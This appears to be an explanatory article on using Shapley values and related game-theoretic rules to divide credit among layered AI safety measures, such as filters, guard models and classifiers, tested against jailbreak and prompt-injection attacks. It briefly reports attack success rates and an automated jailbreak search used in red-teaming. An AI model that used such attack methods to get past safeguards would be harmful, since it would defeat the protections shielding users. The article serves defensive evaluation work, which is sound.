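# Shapley-value attribution for combinations of safety measures: what efficiency and pairwise interaction terms can and cannot tell a designer

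## How is credit divided among safeguards that work together?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Its early uses were in economics, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to estimate how much each input feature adds to a prediction, or how much each block of training data adds to a model's accuracy. It can also divide the protective effect of several AI safety measures among them.

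Developers seldom rely on a single measure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a prompt filter and a guard model (a second model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful), sometimes with a probe that reads the main model's internal activations or a change to how the main model picks its next words. If one of these misses an attack, another may catch it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets a minimum standard of attacks that a model should resist, recommends the same arrangement, traditionally called defence in depth in security.

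Suppose a system built this way stops 80 out of 100 test attacks, which are prompts designed to draw harmful output from the model, and would stop none with all its safety measures off. The measures use computing time, and filters block some harmless requests by mistake, so the designer wants to know what each measure is worth.

A *safeguard* is one measure that the designer can switch on or off. The *portfolio* $N$ is the full set of $n$ safeguards under study. A *coalition* $S$, a term from game theory, is any selection of safeguards from the portfolio that is on while the rest are off. The *value function* $v$ gives each coalition a number, here the number of test attacks it stops. The *marginal contribution* of safeguard $i$ to a coalition is the change in that number when $i$ is added, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

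Shapley values divide only the improvement over the empty coalition's score, which is the score with no safeguards on. That score need not be zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests. With no safeguards on, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time, so the model already resisted about 26 requests in 100.

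### Three safeguards and 80 attacks

A small invented portfolio makes the difficulty visible. It has three safeguards, A, B and C.

| Safeguards switched on | Attacks stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 60 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 20 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 80 |
| B and C | 80 |
| A, B and C | 80 |

A and B, which might be two input filters that different teams trained on the same data, stop the same 60 attacks. C stops 20 others, and the remaining 20 get past every safeguard.

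One way to credit a safeguard is to test it by itself. Its *effect alone* is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, which is 60 for A, 60 for B and 20 for C. Developers of individual safeguards normally report this kind of figure. In the Vicuna experiment, the guard model alone cut the attack's success rate from 74 per cent to 3 per cent, and a safeguard that queries the model on several scrambled copies of the prompt cut it to 65 per cent. In the invented portfolio, the three effects sum to 140 although the portfolio stops only 80 attacks, because the sum counts twice the 60 attacks that both A and B stop.

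Engineers often instead remove one component from the finished system to see what breaks. The *leave-one-out effect* is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the loss when safeguard $i$ is removed and the others stay. Removing only A or only B lets no additional attacks through, because the other still stops the same ones. Removing C lets 20 more through. The three effects sum to 20, so 60 of the 80 stopped attacks are credited to no safeguard. If a designer took the two zeros to mean that A and B were worthless and removed both, all 60 of those attacks would get through.

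The errors can also go the other way. One component might only flag suspicious requests, while another only blocks flagged ones. Neither stops any attacks by itself, but together they stop 50. Effect alone gives neither component any credit, while leave-one-out gives each credit for 50, for a total of 100.

Effect alone measures what a safeguard adds when it is installed before all the others, which is the right number for someone who will install only that one. Leave-one-out measures what it adds when it is installed after all the others, which is the right number for someone about to remove it from a running system. The Shapley value averages what the safeguard adds in these two positions and in every position in between.

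### Averaging over orders

One way to divide credit is to add the safeguards to the portfolio one at a time and credit each with whatever it adds. The result depends on the order: whichever of A and B is added first gets credit for all 60 shared attacks, and the other gets none. Because no order is better justified than any other, the rule averages each safeguard's credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for three safeguards. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value this way, as a player's expected marginal worth when the players line up at random.

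| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley values are therefore 30 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. Each row sums to 80, so the means do too.

In symbols, let $P_i^{\pi}$ be the set of safeguards that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. There are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders, and the Shapley value of $i$ is

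$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Many orders repeat the same comparison. When A arrives third, it makes no difference whether B or C came first, because A joins the same coalition either way. Collecting the repeats gives an equivalent formula that runs over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

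The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. The members of $S$ have $|S|!$ possible orders, and the safeguards after $i$ have $(n-|S|-1)!$. With three safeguards, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of the other two. A's marginal contributions are 60 to the empty coalition, 0 to B, 60 to C, and 0 to B and C together. The weighted sum is 20 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 30, as before.

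Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, apply both formulas to a related problem. Their players are types of jailbreak attack (prompts that get a model past its safety training), and a coalition's value is how much safer a model becomes when its developer uses the coalition's attacks for defence. They use effect alone and leave-one-out as baselines.

The two simple measures also fail when safeguards overlap only partly, rather than duplicating each other perfectly as A and B do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with three layers facing direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the system's rules. The model itself refuses 60 per cent of these attempts, an input classifier catches 70 per cent and an output filter catches 50 per cent.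 The example assumes these rates and also assumes that the layers fail independently. Then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6 per cent of attempts get through, and the three layers together stop 94 per cent. The same assumptions give the value of every smaller coalition, and the three kinds of credit can be calculated from these values.

| Layer | Effect alone | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
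| Model's own refusals | 60 | 9 | 31 |
| Input classifier | 70 | 14 | 38.5 |
| Output filter | 50 | 6 | 24.5 |
| Sum | 180 | 29 | 94 |

None of the three layers duplicates another, and all are useful by any standard. Yet the effects each layer has alone add up to almost twice their combined effect, and the leave-one-out effects add up to less than a third of it.

A similar tension appears in one of Shapley's own examples, a market where each trader owns one glove, a left and right pair sells for a dollar, and odd gloves are worthless. With one left glove and two right ones, the market can still make its one pair if either owner of a right glove leaves, so leave-one-out gives both of them zero credit. A competitive market would also price right gloves at zero, because they are in oversupply. Under the Shapley value, each owner of a right glove gets a sixth of a dollar, because each completes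 the pair in one of the six possible orders. The owner of the left glove gets the remaining two thirds, so a redundant player keeps some credit, though less than a scarce one.

### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders is one procedure among many that a designer could invent. The case for it rests on a theorem. Shapley listed properties that any reasonable division ought to have and proved that only one rule has them all. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state them as four axioms, which read as follows when the players are safeguards:

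- Efficiency: the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole measured effect of the portfolio. (The name has nothing to do with cost or speed.)
- Symmetry: two safeguards that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same credit.
- Null player: a safeguard that changes the value of no coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if the designer adds two value functions together, such as the scores from two sets of test attacks, each safeguard's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for the parts.

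According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* article, Shapley originally listed three axioms, the first of which combined efficiency and the null player property. His list is equivalent to one that states those two properties separately.

Effect alone and leave-one-out already satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. Rescaling the effects restores efficiency but loses additivity. Multiplying the effects 60, 60 and 20 by 80/140 gives credits of about 34.3, 34.3 and 11.4, which sum to 80. C now gets 11.4, although it stops 20 attacks that nothing else stops. The credits also depend on how the attacks are grouped into test sets. If the 60 shared attacks and the other 40 are scored and rescaled separately, the credits total 30, 30 and 20 instead.

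The axioms fully determine the split in this example. Each attack can be treated as a separate game, worth 1 to any coalition that stops it. For each of the 60 shared attacks, C is a null player and receives nothing. A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal credit, and efficiency sets each share at one half. For each of the 20 attacks that only C stops, C receives the full point. By additivity, the credit from each attack is summed, which gives A and B 30 points each and C 20. Whenever a coalition stops exactly those attacks that at least one of its members would stop alone, the Shapley value assigns one point to every stopped attack and divides it equally among the safeguards able to stop it.

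The flagging and blocking components above are an exception, because together they stop attacks that neither stops alone. The general proof therefore uses different games, in which a coalition earns a fixed amount only if it contains every member of a given group. Players outside the group get nothing by the null player axiom, and members split the amount equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function is a sum of such games, some with negative amounts. The running example is the sum of games worth 60 for A, 60 for B, 20 for C and −60 for the pair A and B, so A's credit is 60 minus half of 60, which is again 30.

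The theorem takes the value function $v$ as given and shows how to divide the value among the safeguards. It cannot establish whether $v$ measures the right thing, or whether the axioms suit safeguards as well as they suit business partners.

### The cost of exact values

Both formulas need the value of every coalition. Each safeguard is either on or off, so $n$ safeguards make $2^n$ combinations, which is 8 for three safeguards, 128 for seven, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. An experiment that tests them all is a *full factorial*. Effect alone and leave-one-out need only $n+1$ combinations each, as Zhou and colleagues note.

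The work needed to test a single combination depends on the safeguards and the attacks. An engineer can switch off an input filter in seconds, but removing one ingredient of a model's safety training usually means training another model. Attacks can also take a lot of computation. Alotaibi and Ahmed's portfolio had seven safeguards, and their main attack was a search, fitted to the defence being tested, that ran a population of 24 candidate prompts through 30 generations. A full factorial test of all 128 combinations, with 100 harmful requests, would take 12,800 such searches, or three times as many with the three independent repeats they ran for each safeguard.

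For larger portfolios, the designer can estimate the ordering formula by averaging over a random sample of orders instead of all $n!$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated draws. *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025) explains that the value measured after one player arrives serves as the starting value for the next, so an order of $n$ players needs about $n$ evaluations rather than twice that. The contributions within each order add up to the full value, so efficiency holds exactly however few orders the designer draws, and a correct total is therefore no evidence that the split is accurate.

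In the running example, C adds 20 in every order, so one sampled order is enough to find its credit. A adds 60 when it precedes B and nothing otherwise, so its estimate is 60 times the share of sampled orders in which A came first. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 3 attacks. The estimates for A and B will rarely be equal, so one safeguard will usually look slightly better than the other by chance. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) reports a game whose seven players are data sources for materials research. Two of the sources have exactly equal Shapley values, so sampling more orders cannot show that one ranks above the other.

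That study had measured all 128 coalitions, so it could compare the sampled values with the exact ones. With 3,000 random orders, the largest error across the seven players was typically below 0.001 on the game's own scale. But sampling that many orders would not reduce the testing for a designer with seven safeguards, because 3,000 orders pass through practically all 128 coalitions. It is simpler to test them all. Sampling does reduce the testing for larger portfolios. With twenty safeguards, 100 orders pass through at most 1,742 of the 1,048,576 coalitions.

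*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies the method to choosing passages for a language model to read, proves a bound on the error in credits estimated from a sample of orders. The part of the bound that comes from sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. With twenty safeguards, 100 test attacks and 10,000 orders, the bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that every credit is within about 3.7 attacks of its exact value. The actual error will usually be smaller, since this is a worst-case guarantee, but the sampling could require values for up to about 122,000 different coalitions. The figure of 3.7 also covers only sampling error and assumes that each coalition's value is exact. If those values can each be off by up to some amount, the bound grows by twice that amount.

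Running each sampled order backwards as well improves the estimate with little extra computation. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values whenever the value function contains only effects of single players and of pairs. The manual of a widely used software package had stated this without proof. The running example meets the condition. A, B and C receive credits of 60, 0 and 20 in the order A, B, C, and 0, 60 and 20 in the order C, B, A. The averages, 30, 30 and 20, are the Shapley values.

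Darapaneni and colleagues' three layers do not meet this condition, because some attempts would be stopped by any one of the three, and pairwise terms cannot express that triple overlap. Using one order (the model's own refusals, input classifier, output filter) and its reverse gives these layers 34.5, 31.5 and 28 respectively, while their exact Shapley values are 31, 38.5 and 24.5. Both sets total 94, but the estimate ranks refusals first and the input classifier, which has the largest Shapley value, second. More pairs of orders would correct this, since the paired estimate is also unbiased.

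Another family of methods replaces most of the testing with prediction. The designer measures a sample of coalitions, fits a statistical model that predicts $v(S)$ from the list of safeguards that are on, and computes Shapley values from the predictions. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use decision trees as the model because they can compute the trees' Shapley values exactly and quickly. They then use the same measured coalitions to estimate and correct the trees' errors. The correction reliably improved the estimated credits of single players.

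Zhou and colleagues tried the approach on a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten types of attack and so 1,024 possible coalitions. To measure a coalition, they built safety-training data from its attacks, trained the model on that data and tested the result. A predictor fitted to 150 measured coalitions explained about 83 per cent of the variation in the values of coalitions not used in the fitting, and adding 50 more brought no improvement. Accurate predictions of $v(S)$ do not guarantee accurate credits. On artificial games, where they could calculate every value, they checked the estimated Shapley values directly and found them at least as accurate as those of established estimators. They could not do the same for the real model because they had no complete set of coalition values for it.

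## What does efficiency guarantee, and do the other axioms fit safeguards?

Efficiency, the axiom that the credits sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, rests on a simple cancellation. When safeguards go in one at a time, the score after one arrival is also the score before the next, so only the last score and the first remain:

$$[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\})] + [v(N) - v(\{A,B\})] = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

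This holds for every order, and therefore for any average of orders. No stopped attack enters the accounts twice, and none drops out.

The identity barely constrains how the total is split. In the running example, A, B and C get 30, 30 and 20, but equal shares of about 26.7 would also sum to 80. So would crediting each measure with what it added when it was installed, which gives 60, 0 and 20 if the team installed A first, then B, then C. Averaging these credits over random orders in which B comes before A three quarters of the time gives 15, 45 and 20. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the name "random order value" for any average of this kind. The Shapley value is the one in which every order is equally likely.

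Only the other axioms rule these alternatives out. Equal shares violate the null player axiom, since a fourth safeguard that stopped nothing would be credited with 20. Credit by installation order violates symmetry, because it gives A and B different credit for the same contribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms, and that other rules qualify if any one axiom is dropped. Adding up to the total is therefore no reason to choose Shapley values over the many other splits that also do so.

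### Equal credits, different losses

A and B each get 30, although a designer could remove either one and lose nothing. In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, Lei You (2026) proves from this kind of case that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy. The proof needs only two models that respond identically to every input. Either model scores 1 alone, and the two together also score 1. Each adds 1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

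The paper compares this with its own measure, the peer-inexpressible residual, which is the part of a model's responses that no fixed random mixture of the other models can reproduce. The residual is zero for both models in the proof because each reproduces the other perfectly, so a model can be fully replaceable and still have positive Shapley credit.

The problem extends beyond duplicates. In each of the three portfolios below, C stops 20 attacks that nothing else stops, and the full portfolio stops 80.

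| How A and B work | Shapley values of A, B and C | Loss if only A goes | Loss if A and B both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop the same 60 attacks | 30, 30, 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Each stops a different 30 attacks | 30, 30, 20 | 30 | 60 |
| They stop 60 attacks, but only when both are on | 30, 30, 20 | 60 | 60 |

The credits are the same in every row, so they don't show how much would be lost by removing A. The coalition values do show this, but averaging over orders discards the information.

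Lei You also simulated a dominant model, its clone and a specialist. The clone got high Shapley credit but a residual near zero, while the specialist got little credit but the largest residual. A designer of safeguards should be careful with the residual, because it measures how far a model's behaviour differs from that of its peers, whether or not the difference is useful. The paper also shows that erratic responses can score as high as stable ones.

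### Does efficiency undervalue overlapping safeguards?

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, trace the trouble to the efficiency axiom. They start from the interaction between two players, which is the change in one player's marginal contribution when the other is already present:

$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

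They then rewrite the Shapley value as the player's effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions:

$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) + \sum_{j \neq i} \; \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\, I_{ij}(T).$$

A's effect alone is 60. Its interaction with B is −60 whether C is on or off, with weight 1/3 when C is off and 1/6 when C is on. Its interaction with C is zero. A's credit is therefore 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, and all the credit it loses comes from its overlap with B.

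Their objection is that efficiency made sense in games where players gain by staying together. If no interaction is negative, the Shapley value lies in the *core*, the set of divisions that give every subgroup at least what it could earn by itself. The running example has an empty core. A and B could each stop 60 attacks alone, so a division that satisfied both would need at least 120, and there are only 80 to divide. Business partners in this position would have reason to split up. Safeguards cannot leave, so the usual argument for making them share a fixed total does not apply to them.

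In one of the paper's examples, eight players form two teams, and each team scores as much as its best member present. The first team's members are worth 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the second team's are worth 6, 6, 6 and 7. The player worth 4 gets a Shapley value of 3.25, but the player worth 7 gets only 2.5, because it shares most of its value with three teammates worth nearly as much. Chang and colleagues call this undervaluation and propose a rule called Aggregated Positive Interactions, which keeps the Shapley formula but sets every negative interaction to zero. The two players then get 4 and 7. On a film review that a language model had classed as negative, the new rule highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be".

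In the running example, the rule gives 60, 60 and 20, which is each safeguard's effect alone, so the total is 140 again. The same happens whenever a coalition stops exactly the attacks that at least one member would stop by itself, because no interaction is then positive. When one safeguard flags attacks and another blocks them, the interaction is positive and the rule agrees with the Shapley value. So for most overlapping filters, the rule brings back the double counting that efficiency was meant to prevent. It may still suit someone who wants to know which safeguards can stop many attacks.

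Whether 30 is too little for A depends on how the designer will use the number. If the designer wants fair shares of a joint result, equal credit for substitutes is hard to fault. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) relies on equal credit when it rewards a language model's several attempts at the same problem. It proves that $m$ attempts following the same reasoning path each get $1/m$ of the value the path adds, whereas leave-one-out can underestimate that value.

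Equal credit doesn't tell a designer which measure to remove. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares methods that give each input a share with methods that select a best subset of inputs. Selection methods have their own version of symmetry, in which swapping two interchangeable inputs, A in the best subset and B outside it, gives an equally good subset. Selection methods seem to have no counterpart of efficiency or additivity. In the running example, a selection method would return either A and C or B and C. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly warns that an irrelevant variable in a statistical model can still have a nonzero Shapley value.

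### What a correct total is good for

Because the shares sum to the portfolio's total effect, a designer can say that C accounts for a quarter of it. Without this property, three teams that each reported their own filter's results could claim a total of 140 stopped attacks when the system stopped 80.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *What Is a Skill Worth?* how far off other totals can be. An agent skill is a document of rules, examples and scripts that a language model reads before attempting a task. The researchers divided four skills into units and estimated how much each unit added to the performance of an agent running on GPT-5.5. The measured gain below is the full skill's score minus the score with only the header that triggers the skill, in percentage points.

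| Type of task | Units | Measured gain | Sum of Shapley-style credits | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 16 | 15.0 | 14.6 | −12.5 |
| Questions about office documents | 25 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 87.5 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 49 | 50.0 | 47.9 | −50.0 |
| Simulated household tasks | 48 | 5.0 | 5.2 | −50.0 |

The Shapley-style totals are between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain. This close match doesn't show that the gain was split well, because a bad split would also have matched. Li and colleagues scored every step of an order on the same sample of eight tasks, so the same cancellation as in the first equation above makes the contributions within an order sum to the gain on those tasks. Small gaps remain because the sample changes from order to order, and because the procedure stops early once a partial skill scores within five points of the full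 one.

The leave-one-out totals differ from the measured gains partly because the units overlap or depend on one another, and partly because of noise. For the mathematics questions, the 95 per cent interval for the leave-one-out total runs from −125 to +87.5 points and includes the measured gain. This study's version of leave-one-out also removes each unit together with the units that depend on it, so the total can count the same loss several times.

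Better evidence for the individual credits comes from artificial skills where the researchers planted units with known roles. The Shapley-style credits recovered those roles. Leave-one-out gave each of two redundant units zero credit and counted the joint value of two complementary units twice. In the real spreadsheet skill, removing either of two matching units barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

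The researchers also deleted units from lowest credit to highest. Across the four skills, this preserved performance somewhat better than deleting by leave-one-out effect, an advantage of 0.026 in the area under the curve of score against amount deleted. The same order can be a poor choice for a portfolio of safeguards. In the running example, it would remove C first because C has the lowest credit, but C is the only safeguard whose removal lets any attack through.

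The credits are "Shapley-style" because the study drew only orders that respect dependencies within the document. For instance, a rule that refers to a script cannot come before the script. The study also did not draw these orders with equal probability. The credits satisfy efficiency whichever orders are drawn, but they may not satisfy symmetry.

### Axioms written for players with claims

Safeguards, unlike the people or companies in a cooperative game, cannot claim a share or threaten to leave, so a designer needs some other reason to accept each axiom. *Feature Importance* (2023) raises the same problem for statistical models. It notes that Shapley's axioms were meant for players in a game, and questions why a variable's importance should depend on every possible smaller model.

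Two thirds of A's credit (20 of its 30 attacks) comes from a system in which A is the only safeguard switched on. Few designers would deploy that system. The smaller coalitions could describe the system when some safeguards have failed, but then the weights should reflect how often each safeguard fails. If B were out of service 1 per cent of the time, and A and C never were, A's expected contribution would be 0.6 attacks out of 100 rather than 30.

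Symmetry gives two safeguards equal credit when their marginal contributions are equal, even if they differ in other ways that matter to the designer. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) says this reflects anonymity. A might cost ten times as much to run as B. A might also stop working on all 60 attacks at once when attackers change their wording, while B loses effectiveness gradually. If $v$ counts only stopped attacks on a fixed test set, both still get 30. A designer can build some of these differences into $v$, for example by subtracting a penalty for running costs.

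Another option is to give up symmetry. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* starts from a "copier attack", in which one contributor copies another's work and so takes part of the other's pay. One defence is to use only orders in which the original comes before the copy. If B were a copy of A, this would give A 60 and B nothing. That seems right for paying people for their data, but it helps less with safeguards, where the copy may be cheaper or faster than the original.

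The null player axiom is easier to accept, but it applies only to the tested attacks. A filter built for a kind of attack that the test set lacks will get zero credit, however useful it is. A filter can also appear active in the logs without affecting the result. If one filter marks a request and a second then blocks it, the first contributed nothing to that result if the second would have blocked the request anyway. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) computes credits from the record of a single run, and uses a logical simplification to remove participants that contributed nothing before dividing the credit.

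The converse of the axiom is false, because a safeguard with zero credit can still have an effect. Chang and colleagues note that positive and negative contributions can cancel. In a portfolio of two safeguards, one that stops 10 more attacks when added first but lets 10 more through when added second gets zero credit.

Additivity, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates with pooled datasets, has the clearest practical use because it lets a designer break down a safeguard's credit by type of attack. Suppose 40 of the 60 shared attacks ask the model to play a character and the other 20 hide the request in a code. A's credit of 30 is then 20 for role-play plus 10 for codes. This works because the total number of stopped attacks is a sum over types, which is not true of a score based only on the worst type.

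*Feature Importance* questions whether importance should be additive when variables interact. Replacing additivity can still lead to the Shapley value, though. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) presents a different set of axioms, due to the economist Peyton Young, which replaces additivity with marginality. Marginality requires a player's credit to be the same in any two games where its marginal contributions are the same. Only the Shapley value satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry together. Marginality is a reasonable requirement for safeguards, because if a new test changes what B and C add but not what A adds to any coalition, A's credit should not change.

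### Who counts as a player

All the axioms take the list of players as given. In the running example without B, A and C still stop 80 attacks, with credits of 60 and 20. Adding B lowers A's credit from 60 to 30, although A has not changed and the system stops exactly the same attacks. A second copy of A would lower the credit to 20. A team tracking A's credit across releases might look for a fault in A that does not exist.

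*Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) notes that removing a null player leaves every other player's Shapley value unchanged. Removing a duplicate can change those values because the duplicate would contribute if the original were absent.

In the running example, A and B together keep the 60 that A had before, because C stops different attacks. If the other safeguards overlap with the duplicated one, the duplicates' combined share can rise and the others' shares fall. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies games with diminishing returns, in which a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one it contains. It proves that when a player in such a game splits into two identical copies, their combined Shapley value is never lower than the original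 player's.

In Darapaneni and colleagues' three-layer portfolio (the model's own refusals, an input classifier and an output filter), duplicating the input classifier increases its total credit. The classifier raises the share of attempts stopped by 70 percentage points when it is added first, 31.5 on average when it is added second, and 14 when it is added last. Its Shapley value is the plain average of these, 38.5. With an exact copy in the portfolio, the weights shift from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, because the earlier of two copies tends to be added sooner than a single classifier would be. The two copies together get 47.8 points. The portfolio still stops 94 per cent of attempts, so the combined credit of the refusals and the output filter falls by 9.3 points. As more copies are added, their combined credit approaches 70, the classifier's effect alone.

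The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition of the other players. Han and colleagues show that when a player makes one copy of itself, the player and its copy together receive the same credit as the player did before. However, a second copy lowers the combined credit by a quarter. The Banzhaf value also does not satisfy efficiency in general. On the three layers without copies, it distributes 88.75 of the 94 points.

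Splitting a safeguard into parts that need each other also raises its credit. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the example of two data providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. If one provider registers its data as two accounts, and the data have value only when all three accounts are present, each account gets 1/3 and that provider gets 2/3. Similarly, if a flagging component and a blocking component stop 50 attacks together and none apart, each gets credit for 25. If the flagging team lists its component as two modules, both necessary, the two modules together get 33.3.

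Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every listed player its exact Shapley value and make such splits unprofitable in all cases. They instead cluster entries that appear to be copies, keep a standard version of each cluster's contents, and calculate credit for each cluster. In tests on artificial data, providers who submitted copies and near-copies under several names received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clustering. Comparing contents cannot detect a split into dissimilar pieces, so the method then needs evidence of who owns them. A designer usually has that evidence for safeguards.

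### Groups and links

A cluster's credit can also differ from the sum of its members' credits. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) describe this conflict for model inputs in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. If an analyst treats "raining" as one input, its Shapley value need not equal the sum of the values of "rain" and "-ing" treated as two inputs. They argue that analysts should accept and explain the conflict, and they define a score for a cluster that is distinct from the Shapley value of the cluster treated as one player.

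The conflict appears in the three-layer example if one vendor supplies both the input classifier and the output filter. The two layers get 38.5 and 24.5 points as separate players, 63 in total, but only 59.5 as a single player. The difference comes from the 21 per cent of attempts that each of the three layers would stop on its own. The vendor gets two thirds of the credit for these attempts (14 points) when its layers count separately, and half (10.5 points) when they count as one. The right total depends on whether the designer can buy the two layers separately.

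The *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, keeps the two levels consistent. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes it as first calculating Shapley values with each group treated as a single player, then dividing each group's value among its members. Averaging each member's contribution over only the orders in which group members arrive next to each other gives the same result. The three layers have four such orders instead of six. The input classifier adds 70, 35, 28 and 14 in these orders, for an average of 36.75.

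| Layer | Shapley value, three separate players | Owen value, vendor's layers grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | 31 | 34.5 |
| Input classifier | 38.5 | 36.75 |
| Output filter | 24.5 | 22.75 |
| Vendor's two layers together | 63 | 59.5 |

*New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) uses the term "quotient game property" for the guarantee that a group's members together receive exactly what the group would receive as a single player. This guarantee also solves the problem of the copied input classifier. If the designer groups the two copies, they share 38.5 between them, and the other two layers return to 31 and 24.5.

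The designer still has to choose the groups. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) explains the Owen value through players who form a labour union to improve their bargaining position. Safeguards do not bargain, and in this example forming a group lowers the vendor's credit. The designer therefore needs a practical reason to group safeguards, such as a single contract or shared training data that makes two filters fail together.

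The *Myerson value*, introduced by Roger Myerson in 1977, assumes that players can cooperate only if a chain of links connects them within the coalition. A coalition's value is then the sum of the values of its connected parts, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game. Suppose the flagging and blocking components communicate only through a router that stops nothing by itself. If $v$ does not account for the router, the ordinary Shapley value gives the two components 25 each and the router zero. The Myerson value gives all three 16.7, because the pair cannot work without the connection. Cutting either of the router's links would reduce the shares of the components at both ends of that link by the same amount.

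A designer who tests real coalitions may not need the Myerson correction. With the router off, the flags never reach the blocking component, so the measured $v$ already reflects the failure. The correction can also distort the credits when safeguards overlap without communicating. A, B and C have no links, so the Myerson calculation treats each as a separate part and adds up their values. The credits are 60, 60 and 20, and the 60 shared attacks are again counted twice.

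## What does a pairwise interaction term show, and what does it miss?

In the running example, the *pairwise interaction* of A and B shows that both stop the same attacks, which their credits of 30 each do not show. This interaction is the quantity $I_{ij}(T)$ that Chang and colleagues used to rewrite the Shapley value. It is the change in one safeguard's marginal contribution when the other is already on. The *context* $T$ is the set of other safeguards that are on. A positive interaction means that the two safeguards together add more in that context than the sum of what each adds separately, and a negative one means that they add less. The interaction is −60 for A and B and zero for the other two pairs, whether the remaining safeguard is off or on.

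Each pair has $2^{n-2}$ contexts, which is two for a portfolio of three safeguards but 32 for a portfolio of seven, so designers usually want an average. The *Shapley interaction index* is the weighted average

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, I_{ij}(T).$$

Each context size has the same total weight, $1/(n-1)$, divided equally among the contexts of that size. With three safeguards, the contexts with the third safeguard off and on each get half the weight. The index for A and B is therefore −60.

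Grabisch and Roubens gave this index its axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They observed that a Shapley value measures what a player adds on average but does not explain why that average is large or small. They believed that nobody in cooperative game theory had measured interaction before. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal later traced the formula for pairs to Guillermo Owen in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*.

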